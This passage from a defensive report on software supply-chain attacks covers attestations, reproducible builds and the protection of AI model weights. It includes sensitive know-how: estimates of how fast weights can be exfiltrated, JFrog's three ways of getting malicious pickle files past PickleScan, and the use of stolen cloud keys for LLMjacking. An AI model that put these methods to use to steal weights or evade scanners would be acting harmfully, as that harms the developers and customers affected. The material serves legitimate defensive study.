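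| mistralai 2.4.6 | An upload that bypassed Mistral's release workflow | None from that workflow | Fail, if the policy requires one |

PyPI accepts attestations only from trusted publishers, and in March LiteLLM still published with a stored credential, so even its genuine releases had no attestations. A team that required them would have had to reject every version of LiteLLM. The missing attestation on 1.82.8 would not have looked unusual to a team that already used the package.

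For Trivy, an attestation from the release pipeline would have correctly listed Aqua's repository and workflow. The useful evidence would have been the source commit, which contained the attackers' build instructions. A policy that required proof of review for that commit could have blocked the release, provided the attackers couldn't also use their access to forge the review.

GitHub's immutable releases come with a different kind of attestation, which the Eclipse Foundation says links a release to its repository and commit. The attestation can show that nobody has replaced a file since publication, but it doesn't record how the project built the file.

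The Mistral case is the best argument for checking provenance. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* notes that Mistral's repository had no tag, commit or release run for version 2.4.6, so Mistral's release workflow couldn't have produced an attestation for it. A policy that required one would have blocked the worm's Python release, though it would have let in the TanStack packages that started the outbreak.

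Attestations are optional on both npm and PyPI, so many harmless packages have none. A missing attestation is much more suspicious if earlier versions of the package had one. A team can record which of its dependencies publish attestations, then block any new version of those packages that lacks one until somebody finds out why.

LiteLLM's move to trusted publishing after March let its users run this kind of check. The check would have exposed another direct upload with a stolen password. But in October the attackers published the malicious version through LiteLLM's own pipeline, and an attestation from that pipeline would probably have matched the policy.

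## Rebuilding a release to compare it

A package's attestation can match a team's policy even when malware changed the package during the build, as happened at TanStack. To detect such a change, someone else can rebuild the package from the same source and compare the result with the published file. This works best when the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who repeats it from the same source and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit.

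Rebuilders compare the hash of their own build with the hash of the release. A match is strong evidence that the original build was not tampered with, because an attacker who altered it would have had to alter the rebuild in exactly the same way. A mismatch is weaker evidence of tampering, because many harmless differences also change a file's hash.

### Why two builds of the same source differ

A package is usually a compressed archive that stores the time someone last changed each file. Two builds a minute apart can therefore have different hashes even if every program inside them is the same. Other details get into the file in similar ways:

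| Cause | How it changes the file | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Build time | The build tool writes today's date into a manual page or archive | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a fixed time that many tools use instead of the clock |
| File order | Another disk lists the same files in a different order | Sort the names before packing the files |
| Folder path | The compiler records where the source was, such as `/home/anna/project` | Build in a fixed folder or tell the compiler to leave the path out |
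| Tool versions | A newer compiler generates different machine code | Record the exact versions and install them again |
| Machine settings | The build records the time zone, language or kernel version | Use fixed settings or stop recording them |
| Random values | The build tool invents a new identifier each time | Use a fixed seed |
| Downloads | A website has changed since the first build | Keep a copy of each downloaded file and check its hash |
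| Signatures | Only the publisher has the private key | Remove signatures before comparing |

A developer can look for these causes by building the release twice under different conditions. The program disorderfs, for example, changes the order in which the system lists files.

Some causes of differences between builds appear only later. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps developers remove such differences, describes a user who could not reproduce Arch Linux's `grep` package, although Arch's own rebuilder had succeeded. The build downloaded translations from a website, so the result depended on when it ran.

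### How to rebuild a release

An independent rebuild takes six steps:

1. Find the exact source commit. Start with the release's tag or attestation, then check that the commit belongs to the project's history.
2. Write down the build instructions, including the language version, build tool and command. Read the project's release workflow for this information, but don't run it.
3. Prepare a clean machine that shares no cache or credentials with the original pipeline, and install the recorded tools.
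4. Set the date, folder and language from the original build, then build the package.
5. Download the published file, remove any signature and compare the hashes.
6. If they match, publish the result with the instructions so that others can repeat it. If they don't, find out why before using the release.

Finding the right commit to rebuild can be hard. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes how macaron, a rebuilding tool from Oracle, tried to rebuild version 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun but built version 1.5.1 instead. Macaron used the commit listed in the package's attestation. That commit had started the release workflow, but a later one changed the version number. Oracle has since fixed this.

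### Reading a mismatch

The rebuilder should first build the package a second time on the same machine. If the two rebuilt files differ, the build isn't reproducible, and the mismatch with the published file is weak evidence of tampering. If they match each other but not the published file, the cause is probably a difference in tools or settings, or tampering.

The program diffoscope can then unpack both files and show where they differ. In Python packages, the differences are often in the `WHEEL` file, which names the tool that built the package. Any change to `WHEEL` also alters `RECORD`, a list of hashes for the package's other files, so one harmless difference can look like two.

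A change in the program's code is suspicious unless it affects only comments or formatting. An extra file, a new dependency or a new installation script also needs an explanation. For example, a comparison of LiteLLM 1.82.8 with its source would have shown the extra file `litellm_init.pth`.

Dietrich and White wrote a program, daleq4py, to sort harmless differences from the rest. Its rules ignore differences in comments, line endings and the version of a known build tool, and it records which rule it used each time. The rules could in principle hide a malicious change, so the researchers reviewed them by hand, but they have no machine-checked proof that the rules are safe.

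### What a rebuild of Trivy 0.69.4 would have shown

The attackers' commit for Trivy 0.69.4 changed two workflow files but none of the program's source code. It replaced GitHub's code-fetching action with a forged version and set the release tool to skip validation. When the release job ran, the forged action downloaded four source files from the attackers' server, including a new `main.go`, the file where the program starts. The compiler then built them into the official program.

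Homebrew compiled the same commit without the altered workflow, so its copy was clean. Proulx records that Homebrew's bot proposed the update at 18:05 UTC and the project accepted it at 19:36, while the attack was still under way. Chainguard also builds its Trivy images from source, according to Robert. By contrast, the security advisory that Wiz reproduces lists Linux packages and container images among the channels that carried the malicious build.

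Compiling from source protected Homebrew's users, but exposing the attack would also have required comparing a clean build with Aqua's file. Homebrew's copy would not have been ideal for this, because its build settings probably differed from Aqua's. Someone who rebuilt the program with Aqua's settings could have looked for code in the official version that was missing from the source, such as the contents of the attackers' `scand.go`.

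The rebuilder would also have had to avoid Aqua's release workflow. Anyone who reran it while the attackers' server was online could have downloaded the same four files and got a match that made the release look safe.

### When the published source is malicious

A rebuild would not have exposed the stealer in the altered `trivy-action` tags, because it was in the action's published source. Aqua Security found it in lines 4 to 105 of the `entrypoint.sh` script. A rebuild from one of those tags would have included the same script and matched the release.

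The backdoor in xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include, shows why the choice of source matters. In early 2024, a maintainer who had spent about two years gaining trust within the project released two malicious versions. The backdoor's machine code was in test files in the public repository, but the script that activated it was only in the released source archives. A rebuild would therefore have differed from the malicious program only if it used the repository instead of those archives.

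Rebuilders therefore also need to compare source archives with the repository. Li, Jiang and colleagues wrote VCAligner to do this by comparing file contents instead of relying on version tags. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that tags appeared to work for 85 percent of the 2,984 PyPI packages the team studied. For the rest, people would have had to check more than 10.3 million commits, which VCAligner reduced to fewer than 65,000.

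The table applies the same comparison to the main attacks:

| Release | Source of the malicious code | Result of a rebuild from the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Files downloaded during the build | Mismatch |
| `trivy-action` tags | The commits the tags pointed to | Match |
| xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | Test files and an altered source archive | Mismatch |
| 84 TanStack versions | Malware from a poisoned cache | Mismatch, if the rebuilder avoids the cache |
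| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | The attackers' own upload | No release tag; mismatch with the main branch |
| mistralai 2.4.6 | The attackers' own upload | No commit to rebuild |

TanStack is the best argument for rebuilding in addition to checking provenance.

### How many rebuilders are enough?

A rebuilder can be compromised too, so a careful user may want several to agree. If a user has three rebuilders, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of being under an attacker's control, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

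If all three rebuilders must agree, one broken rebuilder can also block a genuine release. A user could instead accept a release that two of the three confirm. The chance that at least two rebuilders are compromised is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.00725.

These figures hold only if the rebuilders have nothing important in common. If all three start from the same base image, and that image has a 1 percent chance of being malicious, the total probability becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 0.0101.

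| Confirmations required | Chance that compromised rebuilders could approve a bad release |
|---|---|
| One rebuilder | 0.05 |
| Both of two | 0.0025 |
| Two of three | 0.00725 |
| All three | 0.000125 |
| All three, with a shared base image | 0.0101 |

The shared image makes the three rebuilders about 80 times less safe, and less safe than two fully independent ones. A shared compiler or scanner has the same effect. If all three had installed the Trivy 0.69.4 scanner on their build machines, the attackers could have reached them all on the same day. The rebuilders should therefore have different operators, cloud accounts and scanning arrangements.

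Debian users can already try such a policy. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration of repro-threshold, a program that checks for signed confirmation from two rebuilders before it lets the computer install a package. The user can change how many confirmations it requires. It also blocks a package if any of its dependencies lacks confirmation, so one unreproducible library can prevent many programs from being installed.

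### Can rebuilders trust the compiler?

Rebuilders can easily use different cloud accounts, but they usually need the same compiler version to get identical files. If that compiler is malicious, they may all reproduce the same malicious program.

In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how an attacker could hide this kind of backdoor:

1. Change a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program.
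2. Make it also recognise its own source code and add both changes to any new copy of the compiler.
3. Build the malicious compiler, then restore the original source.

The compiler's source is now clean, but every compiler built with the malicious copy inherits the backdoor. Reading the source or rebuilding it with the same compiler won't reveal the backdoor.

David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, proposed a reply called diverse double-compiling. Suppose a team wants to check compiler A and has an unrelated compiler, B:

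1. Compile A's source with B. This gives a working copy of A, although its machine code differs from the official copy because B translates programs differently.
2. Use the new copy to compile A's source again.
3. Compare the result with the official copy of A, which its developers built from the same source using A itself.

If A has no backdoor and its builds are reproducible, the files in the last step should be identical, because two copies of the same compiler translated the same source. A difference could mean a backdoor or an uncontrolled build setting. The method fails only if B, or something else both builds rely on, has a compatible backdoor.

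B can be slow and simple, since the team uses it only for the check. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that Laurent Huberdeau wrote a C compiler for this purpose, pnut, which can build itself from readable source on any standard Unix shell. People therefore have to trust less machine code.

For most AI teams, a poisoned scanner or stolen token is much more likely than Thompson's attack. Diverse double-compiling makes more sense for organisations that supply compilers and base images to others.

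### Results from Debian

Years of work have made most packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, reproducible. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *reproducible builds in language package managers* that the first mass rebuild, in September 2013, reproduced only 24 percent of Debian's packages. In a more recent test of Debian's next version, Reproducible Builds reproduced 95.4 percent.

That test builds each package twice under different conditions, so it can't show whether an attacker changed the copy that Debian distributes. A separate service, reproduce.debian.net, tries to recreate the distributed files. Gevers, of Debian's release team, argues that this is what matters to users, even though some people call it the easier test.

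Since May 2026, Debian has blocked the release of new packages that the service can't reproduce and of updates that make a package unreproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Developers can ask for exceptions. The rule probably wouldn't have been practical in 2013, when it would have blocked three-quarters of the packages.

### Results from Python and npm

Python developers have much further to go. Dietrich and White tried to rebuild 10,449 popular PyPI releases with macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild:

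| Result, as a share of all releases tried | macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| The tool built a package | 68% | 57% |
| The package was identical to the published one | 10% | 11% |
| daleq4py found the packages equivalent | 34% | 42% |

The study's own figures for identical packages are higher, at 15.4 and 19.1 percent, because they exclude failed builds. Either way, a team that treated every mismatch as an attack would soon stop reading the warnings. Accepting harmless differences makes rebuilding much more useful but still leaves most releases unconfirmed.

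Small problems can prevent a rebuild, as happened with two versions of LiteLLM. OSS Rebuild failed on version 1.83.13 because it didn't support the project's build tool. macaron failed on a test version of 1.84.0 because it couldn't find the exact build tool that LiteLLM required.

Google started OSS Rebuild in July 2025 to check packages from PyPI, npm and Rust's registry without extra work for their developers. If a rebuild matches the published package after the system removes harmless differences from both, Google publishes a signed attestation and the build instructions. Suozzo (2025), in *Introducing OSS Rebuild*, says these attestations meet SLSA Build Level 3. The project has since added Ruby and Debian packages, but it covers only the most popular packages in each registry, according to Google's *OSS Rebuild* page. A missing attestation therefore isn't a sign of tampering.

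There is less evidence for npm. Dietrich and White cite an earlier study that found similar problems there, but they didn't test npm packages themselves.

PyPI could make rebuilding easier by recording more about each package. In *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, Cannon (2026) points out that packages don't record the location of their source code. Ready-built packages can list the tools that made them, but source packages have no place for such a list. Cannon proposes that build tools fill in this information automatically and that PyPI show when a trusted organisation has reproduced a file. Cannon would keep this optional, which seems sensible while so few packages can be reproduced.

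### Which AI files can people rebuild?

An AI release may include several kinds of files, and some are much easier to rebuild than others:

| File | Can someone else rebuild it exactly? |
|---|---|
| Package containing only Python code | Often, with the right build tools |
| Package with compiled code for GPUs | Sometimes, with the same compilers and target hardware settings |
| Container image | Yes, if its developers fix every input |
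| Model weights converted to another file format | Usually, if the conversion only copies or rounds numbers in a fixed way |
| Compressed model whose settings depend on test runs | Sometimes, with the same test data, software and hardware |
| Weights from a large training run | Usually not |

Many important AI packages contain compiled code, and Dietrich and White excluded 1,731 such releases from their study. Their results therefore don't show how often anyone could rebuild a package like PyTorch.

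Most container images aren't reproducible as their developers leave them. Solarin studied 2,000 GitHub repositories with instructions for building an image, and only 56 percent produced one. Of those images, 2.7 percent were reproducible without changes and about 21 percent after changes to the build settings. The DevGuard project builds its images on both GitHub and GitLab and checks that the hashes match, so the main obstacle seems to be how people write the instructions.

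A rebuild is more likely to succeed soon after a release. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had previously reproduced. They could still build 83 percent, and 94 percent of those were identical to the originals, so they reproduced about 78 percent of the total. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. A team that may need to investigate an old release should therefore keep copies of its dependencies and build tools.

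### Why large training runs are hard to reproduce

Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, but `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Training a large model spreads additions across many chips, and their order can depend on the software, the hardware and which chip finishes first. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny difference can grow.

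The same problem occurs when people use trained models. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in groups, and the group size affected the order of additions. After He changed the software to use the same order for every group size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the unmodified software.

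Training can be made reproducible in a similar way. *Verde* (2025), from the AI company Gensyn, describes software that fixes the order of additions across different kinds of GPU. To repeat a large run, the rebuilder also needs the same data in the same order, the same random numbers, and a record of every restart and change of settings. Few companies publish all of this, and even with it, the rebuilder would have to pay for the training again.

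A company that uses reproducible arithmetic could instead save the model's state at intervals and let an outsider repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training. If an attacker made a single change, an outsider who repeats 1 percent of the stretches has a 1 percent chance of including the one with the change. Rebuilding can provide much stronger evidence for the steps after training, such as converting the weights to another format and packaging them for release.

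## Protecting model weights and AI services

Outsiders can rarely repeat a large training run, so a company can't count on a rebuild to reveal altered weights, and no rebuild would reveal stolen ones. A hijacked pipeline tool could help an attacker steal the weights, alter them, or take the keys and data around them. Each of these needs different access:

| Harm | Access the attacker needs | How a hijacked tool could supply it |
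|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Permission to read the files and a way to send out a very large amount of data | It runs in a job that loads the weights, or finds a credential for the storage |
| Alteration of weights | Permission to write to the files, or control of a job that handles them before release | It changes a file during conversion or packaging, or finds an upload token |
| Theft of keys and data | Permission to read one machine's environment variables, memory or files | It runs in almost any job that holds a secret |

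If a company packs a private model's weights into a container image, a vulnerability scanner that checks the image can read them. If the company instead loads the weights when the service starts, the scanner can't read them. The scan is nearly as useful without the weights, because it looks for outdated software and the weights are mostly numbers.

A compromised scanner on a runner that doesn't hold the model weights may still find a cloud key that can read them. The attacker can then use the key on another computer to download the weights from the company's storage. A traffic limit on the runner won't prevent this, because only the key passes through the runner. The storage should refuse requests from outside the company's own network, even those with a valid key.

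Altering a model may require transferring less data than stealing it. An attacker with an upload token could replace one file in a public model repository, such as a settings file or the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. Changing either can change the model's answers, even if the weights stay the same.

### How long it takes to copy a model

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains why weights are worth stealing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but someone who steals a model's weights needs only its basic design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

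The size of the files gives defenders some time. The number of seconds needed to send a file is:

*t* = 8*S* / *R*

Here *S* is the file's size in bytes and *R* is the connection's speed in bits per second. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to transfer at 100 megabits a second.

| What the attacker sends | At 400 kilobytes an hour | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
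|---|---|---|---|
| A 200-byte key | 2 seconds | Less than a second | Less than a second |
| A small model, 16 gigabytes | 4.6 years | 21 minutes | 13 seconds |
| A compressed large model, 500 gigabytes | 143 years | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
| The full large model, 2 terabytes | 571 years | 44 hours | 27 minutes |

An attacker could copy a large model out over a fast data-centre connection before anyone had read the first alert. Slowing the connection gives the security team time to notice, but it doesn't protect keys, which are small enough to send out quickly under any practical speed limit.

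The attacker may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and a copy that keeps only four bits per weight is a quarter of the size and can still work fairly well. RAND adds that part of some models might be useful alone, and advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model.

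### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then described five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and log who opens them |
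| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Keep weights on servers and off laptops; require hardware security keys |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Restrict how people and programs can use the weights; require two people to approve changes to sensitive code |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Limit all outgoing data in hardware; run only approved software |
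| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except in production |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The levels are a guide for comparing security plans, and a company can't be certified against them. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach Level 5.

Criminal groups such as TeamPCP belong in the Level 3 row, and several Level 3 measures apply to pipeline tools. No outside service may have access to the weights. Code that reads the weights should use as little outside code as possible, and suppliers whose code could reach sensitive material need security as good as the company's own. A scanner that updates itself while running in a job that handles the weights breaks at least the rule on limiting outside code.

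Following them is inconvenient. RAND notes that many popular programs for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, so researchers would have to give up these programs or use them on an isolated network. Its experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

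Even the Level 2 rule about laptops may be too demanding for some companies. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says researchers at AI labs sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, although this will probably become less common. A poisoned code-editor extension on such a laptop could access the weights without going through the release pipeline.

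### Limits on outgoing data

RAND suggests that a company at Level 3 could let researchers run any code on the weights if the results leave slowly enough. Its example is a server that sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 gigabytes a year. That is enough for researchers to read their results but too little to copy a large model.

RAND's other figures are less consistent. RAND suggests limiting total output each year to 1 percent of the weights' size, which is 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. But it also suggests allowing each approved researcher up to 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher could then take out 12 gigabytes a year, and all 50 could take out 600, enough for two compressed copies of the model. A company should set the total first and then divide it among the accounts.

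At Level 4, the limit covers every connection, including the one that carries answers to customers. RAND's example limit is 5 percent of the weights' size per year, but RAND says the figure needs more research. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3,200 bytes a second. If a token (a piece of a word) takes about four bytes, the limit allows roughly 800 tokens a second, enough to serve 16 customers at once at 50 tokens a second each.

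A busy AI service would need many such protected systems, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. An attacker who controlled 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year. This helps explain why the experts disagreed so much about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would seriously disrupt normal work without stopping theft.

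Anthropic began using an early form of this defence in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3, which are mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. The company's systems can block unusual outgoing traffic that could be a theft of weights. Anthropic wants to lower the limits on outgoing traffic until an attacker who has already broken in would struggle to copy a model unnoticed.

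The announcement gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't estimate how long a theft would take. Anthropic reports that setting the limits also forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems. A smaller company could get the same benefit by recording how much data each pipeline job normally sends. It could then easily spot a scan that usually sends 2 megabytes and suddenly sends 20 gigabytes.

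### Two-person approval and approved software

Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to model weights. RAND recommends a similar rule for sensitive code at Level 3, and recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. At Level 4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that handles weights take effect. This guards against attackers who control several employees' computers and could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. The attacker at Xygeni tried something similar.

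These approvals stop a hijacked scanner from copying the weights on its own, but they don't help if the scanner is part of a job that people have already approved. Reviewers therefore need to see which programs and versions the job will run, as well as who asked for it.

A list of approved software can enforce those versions. RAND puts strict lists at Level 4, but Anthropic already uses them on employees' computers under protections meant for attackers below state level. Anthropic's choice looks better after the 2026 attacks, in which criminals poisoned widely trusted tools. RAND warns that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages.

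A list of approved programs that identified Trivy by name would have let in the malicious version 0.69.4, while a list of exact hashes would have blocked it until somebody added its hash. Even a list of hashes could have missed the LiteLLM stealer, because the stealer ran inside Python and the list might have checked only the Python program itself. A company also needs to control the packages, with a lock file or its own registry.

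### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a model server has to decrypt them before using them. Other software with full control of the machine can then usually read them from memory. Confidential computing uses a protected area of the processor to prevent this. The key to the weights exists only in that area, which runs only approved, signed code. In the design RAND recommends, the area sends out only the model's answers.

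This would protect the weights from a poisoned security tool elsewhere on the same server, but not from a poisoned library that the company had approved as part of the model server, because that library would run inside the protected area.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 they considered it immature on the GPUs that run AI models. The GPU versions also didn't protect against someone with physical access to the chip. Anthropic says it has more than 100 security controls but names only a few in its announcement, so it's unclear from the announcement whether confidential computing is one of them. In the full report on its protections, Anthropic expected the first version of them to have flaws that it would need to fix.

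### Signing a model

RAND's levels cover only theft, so a company could meet a high level and still release weights that somebody had altered. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed a standard way to sign models to help users detect changes. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of a free program for signing models of any size and file type.

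The publisher does three things:

1. Compute a hash of each file in the model, including the weights, settings and tokenizer.
2. Put the file names and hashes in a list.
3. Sign the whole list and publish the signature in a separate file.

Signing a release's file list as a whole stops an attacker from combining genuine files from two different releases. For example, an attacker might try to pair new weights with an old settings file that has a known flaw. Each file would be authentic, but together they wouldn't match either signed list.

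According to the *model-signing 1.1.1* documentation, the user's copy of the program first checks the signature, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. In the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user must also state whose signature to expect, as when checking a package's attestation.

Publishers can sign models with Sigstore's temporary keys or with a key of their own. Because Sigstore's log is public, a company that doesn't want to reveal an unreleased model may prefer its own key, which it then has to keep away from its pipeline tools.

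The best time to check a model is just before loading it, on the machine that will run it. If a team checks the files when it downloads them and then leaves them in shared storage for a week, a hijacked tool could change them before they are loaded. Checking a 2-terabyte model by computing its hashes takes about 17 minutes at 2 gigabytes a second, although a server with several processors can divide the work.

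HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the model-signing standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. But signing protects only users who check the signatures of the models they download.

### What a signature can't show about training

A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the named publisher signed them, but not which data the publisher used or whether somebody tampered with the training. If a hijacked tool alters the weights before signing, the altered model gets a valid signature, as the malicious TanStack packages did.

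The format has an optional section for notes, and OpenSSF plans to support more kinds of information there. A developer might eventually use it to describe a model's training data. The signature would then show who made the description, but users would still have to decide whether to believe it.

A company can make it harder to change model weights unnoticed by signing them as soon as they leave the training system and checking that signature before each later step. Suppose it finishes training on Monday, converts the files on Wednesday and publishes on Friday. If it signs the weights on Monday, it can detect any change made before Wednesday's conversion, which it couldn't do if it signed only on Friday. It can then check the conversion by repeating it and comparing the results.

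### Scanners that check model files

Some model files can run code when a user opens them. Many older ones use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. One of those instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs a shell command. A malicious file can therefore steal the user's keys and then load a working model, so that nothing looks wrong.

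PickleScan is a free program that reads these instructions without running them and looks for dangerous ones. In 2025, researchers at the security company JFrog reported three ways to get a malicious file past it:

- They gave an ordinary pickle file a name ending normally used for models from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. PickleScan tried to read the file as a PyTorch archive, failed, and didn't check it as a pickle.
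- They put an error in the checksum of a compressed archive. PickleScan stopped reading, but PyTorch ignored the error and loaded the file.
- They called a dangerous function through a part of a module whose exact name wasn't on PickleScan's list. PickleScan then rated the file as suspicious when it should have rated it as dangerous.

In the first two cases, the scanner and the program that loads the model read the same file differently. PickleScan's developers fixed all three flaws, but similar ones are likely to appear, because a scanner could avoid them only by copying every quirk of every loading program. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a pickle file is safe.

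These flaws let malicious files escape detection but did not let them take over the scanner. However, a model-file scanner has to unpack large, complicated files from strangers, so a different bug could give an attacker control of it. Attackers could also put malicious code in one of its releases, as they did with Trivy. The scanner should run on a disposable machine with no secrets or network connection, and it should work on a copy of the file so that it can't change the original.

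Safer formats remove most of the need for this kind of scan. A safetensors file, for example, contains a short description of the data followed by the numbers, and has no instructions to run. Someone with an old pickle file can convert it, but the conversion usually has to open the pickle, so it should also be done on a disposable machine.

Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function has by default blocked most of the operations a malicious pickle file uses to run code. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw in them let some files run code even with the restriction on. A team that relies on the setting therefore has to keep PyTorch up to date.

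Even when a weights file is safe, the model repository may include unsafe Python code, which Hugging Face's Transformers library will run if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. A team should read that code and pin it to a commit, as it would an action. A safe file format also doesn't guarantee that the model behaves safely. A safetensors file could contain the weights of a model that someone has trained to write insecure code.

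### Stolen keys for AI services

Attackers can start using stolen keys within hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that people downloaded the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of its upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud keys to see which AI models the keys gave access to.

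Wiz linked this to LLMjacking, in which thieves run AI models on a victim's account at the victim's expense. The thieves don't need access to the weights, because they use the model through the provider's normal service. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

Stolen keys can also keep working for months. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont found keys from the March attack that still worked almost five months later, even though the affected organisation insisted it had replaced them.

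A company can reduce the damage from a stolen key by giving each application its own key, with a spending limit and access to only the models it needs. If an application normally costs $40 a day, a limit of $100 leaves room for a busy day but stops a thief from spending thousands overnight. The company should also separate keys used to run models from keys used to manage accounts, because a thief with a management key could raise the limit.

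A spending limit doesn't protect customers' data. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. The complaint alleges that in October 2026 an intruder used internal credentials to reach environment variables, including API keys, connected with some customers' accounts, and that the intruder also reached images of Uber drivers' licences. The allegations don't show that a hijacked tool supplied the credentials, but they describe the same kinds of secrets that the LiteLLM malware collected.

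### The breach at Mercor

Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. On April 1, 2026, it confirmed a security incident. It said it was one of thousands of firms affected by the compromise of LiteLLM, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the company had hired outside investigators.

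Mercor itself stated the link to LiteLLM, but what happened next is less clear. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Nolan writes that nobody had established how the gang got the data, and that Mercor didn't answer questions about the claim. Researchers at Wiz believed TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, which could explain how stolen credentials passed from one group to the other.

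| Statement about the breach | Who made it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed by the company |
| Meta paused its work with Mercor | WIRED, repeated by other outlets | Reported; Meta didn't comment |
| The attackers took up to 4 terabytes | Lapsus$ | A claim, with some samples |
| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people | A lawsuit against Mercor | An allegation |
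| The attackers took AI companies' training methods | Press reports | Possible but unconfirmed |

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the 4-terabyte total as Mercor's finding, then attributes the details to court filings and the hackers. It lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of videos and identity documents. These add up to roughly 4 terabytes, but the total could still come entirely from the attackers.

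The claimed amount is technically possible. To copy 4 terabytes in the eight days between the malicious LiteLLM release and Mercor's confirmation, the attackers would have needed an average speed of about 46 megabits a second, which an ordinary business connection can handle. A limit or an alert could catch such a large, steady flow of data out of the company.

The Next Web and the lawsuit it describes both date the LiteLLM attack to March 27. TechInformed gives the correct date, March 24.

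Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach, according to The Next Web and TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), both of which cite WIRED. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not stop its projects. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that by July Mercor had lost Meta as a customer but was still working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It was also discussing an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its value before the breach.

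Mercor's files might show how its customers choose and grade training data, which could help a competitor even without access to their weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this kind of knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of it can leak in a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A limit on outgoing data that made 2 terabytes of weights take years to copy would still let out a two-page description of a training method immediately.

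AI companies can control some of this by sending a supplier only the instructions and examples it needs for one task, under a project name that doesn't identify the model. They should also ask suppliers for the same inventory of tools that they keep themselves. A supplier that can't say whether it installed a malicious LiteLLM version in March probably won't know whether it has installed the next malicious release.

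### Have attackers stolen weights through a pipeline tool?

Published accounts of the Trivy, LiteLLM and TanStack attacks describe stolen keys, source code and personal data, but don't report that anyone used a hijacked tool to take a private model's weights. By 2024, RAND had counted one leak of a leading model, or arguably two, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Neither leak involved a pipeline tool. Meta's model leaked after the company shared it with researchers, and an employee of a Mistral customer leaked the other.

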